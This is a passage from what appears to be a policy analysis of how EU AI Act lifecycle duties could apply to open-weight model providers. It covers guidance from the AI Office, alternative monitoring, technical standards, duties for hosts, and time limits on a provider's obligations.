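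Guidance written for open weights would address the premise that the duties require control. The AI Office could list the duties that continue after publication, describe adequate monitoring for a provider without logs, and confirm that moving from an API to public weights calls for a new assessment. This could happen fairly quickly without rewriting the Code, because its recitals require signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance. The chairs asked for such continuing guidance when they finished the text, and the Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, with the first review in 2027 at the latest. However, guidance can't add a ban on publication that the Act doesn't contain.

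The recitals leave providers some room to act before then, because they support recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. For example, an open-weight provider could propose a funded programme to find and test altered copies in place of the logs it lacks. It would have to show that the programme works as well as the logs would, which seems unlikely for detecting covert misuse but plausible for tracking how safeguards fail.

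Technical standards would help answer the complaint that the duties demand the impossible, because a provider could show that it had done what the standard requires. Özcan and colleagues consider formal international standards too slow to keep up with AI development, and suggest intermediate steps led by safety institutes.

Other proposals would move some duties to whoever controls the model. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that open-weight models and complex combinations of services fit poorly with the Act's assumptions about who supplies what to whom. Duties for hosts are one response, though they would not cover private copies.

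Legislators could also limit the length of the lifecycle, for example by ending an open-weight provider's duties five years after release. This rule would be simple and would ease the burden on universities and small companies. But hardware gets cheaper, so a model that only large firms can run today may run on an ordinary workstation by the time the duties expire. A better rule would let a provider apply to end its duties once newer models had left serious attackers with no reason to use the old one.
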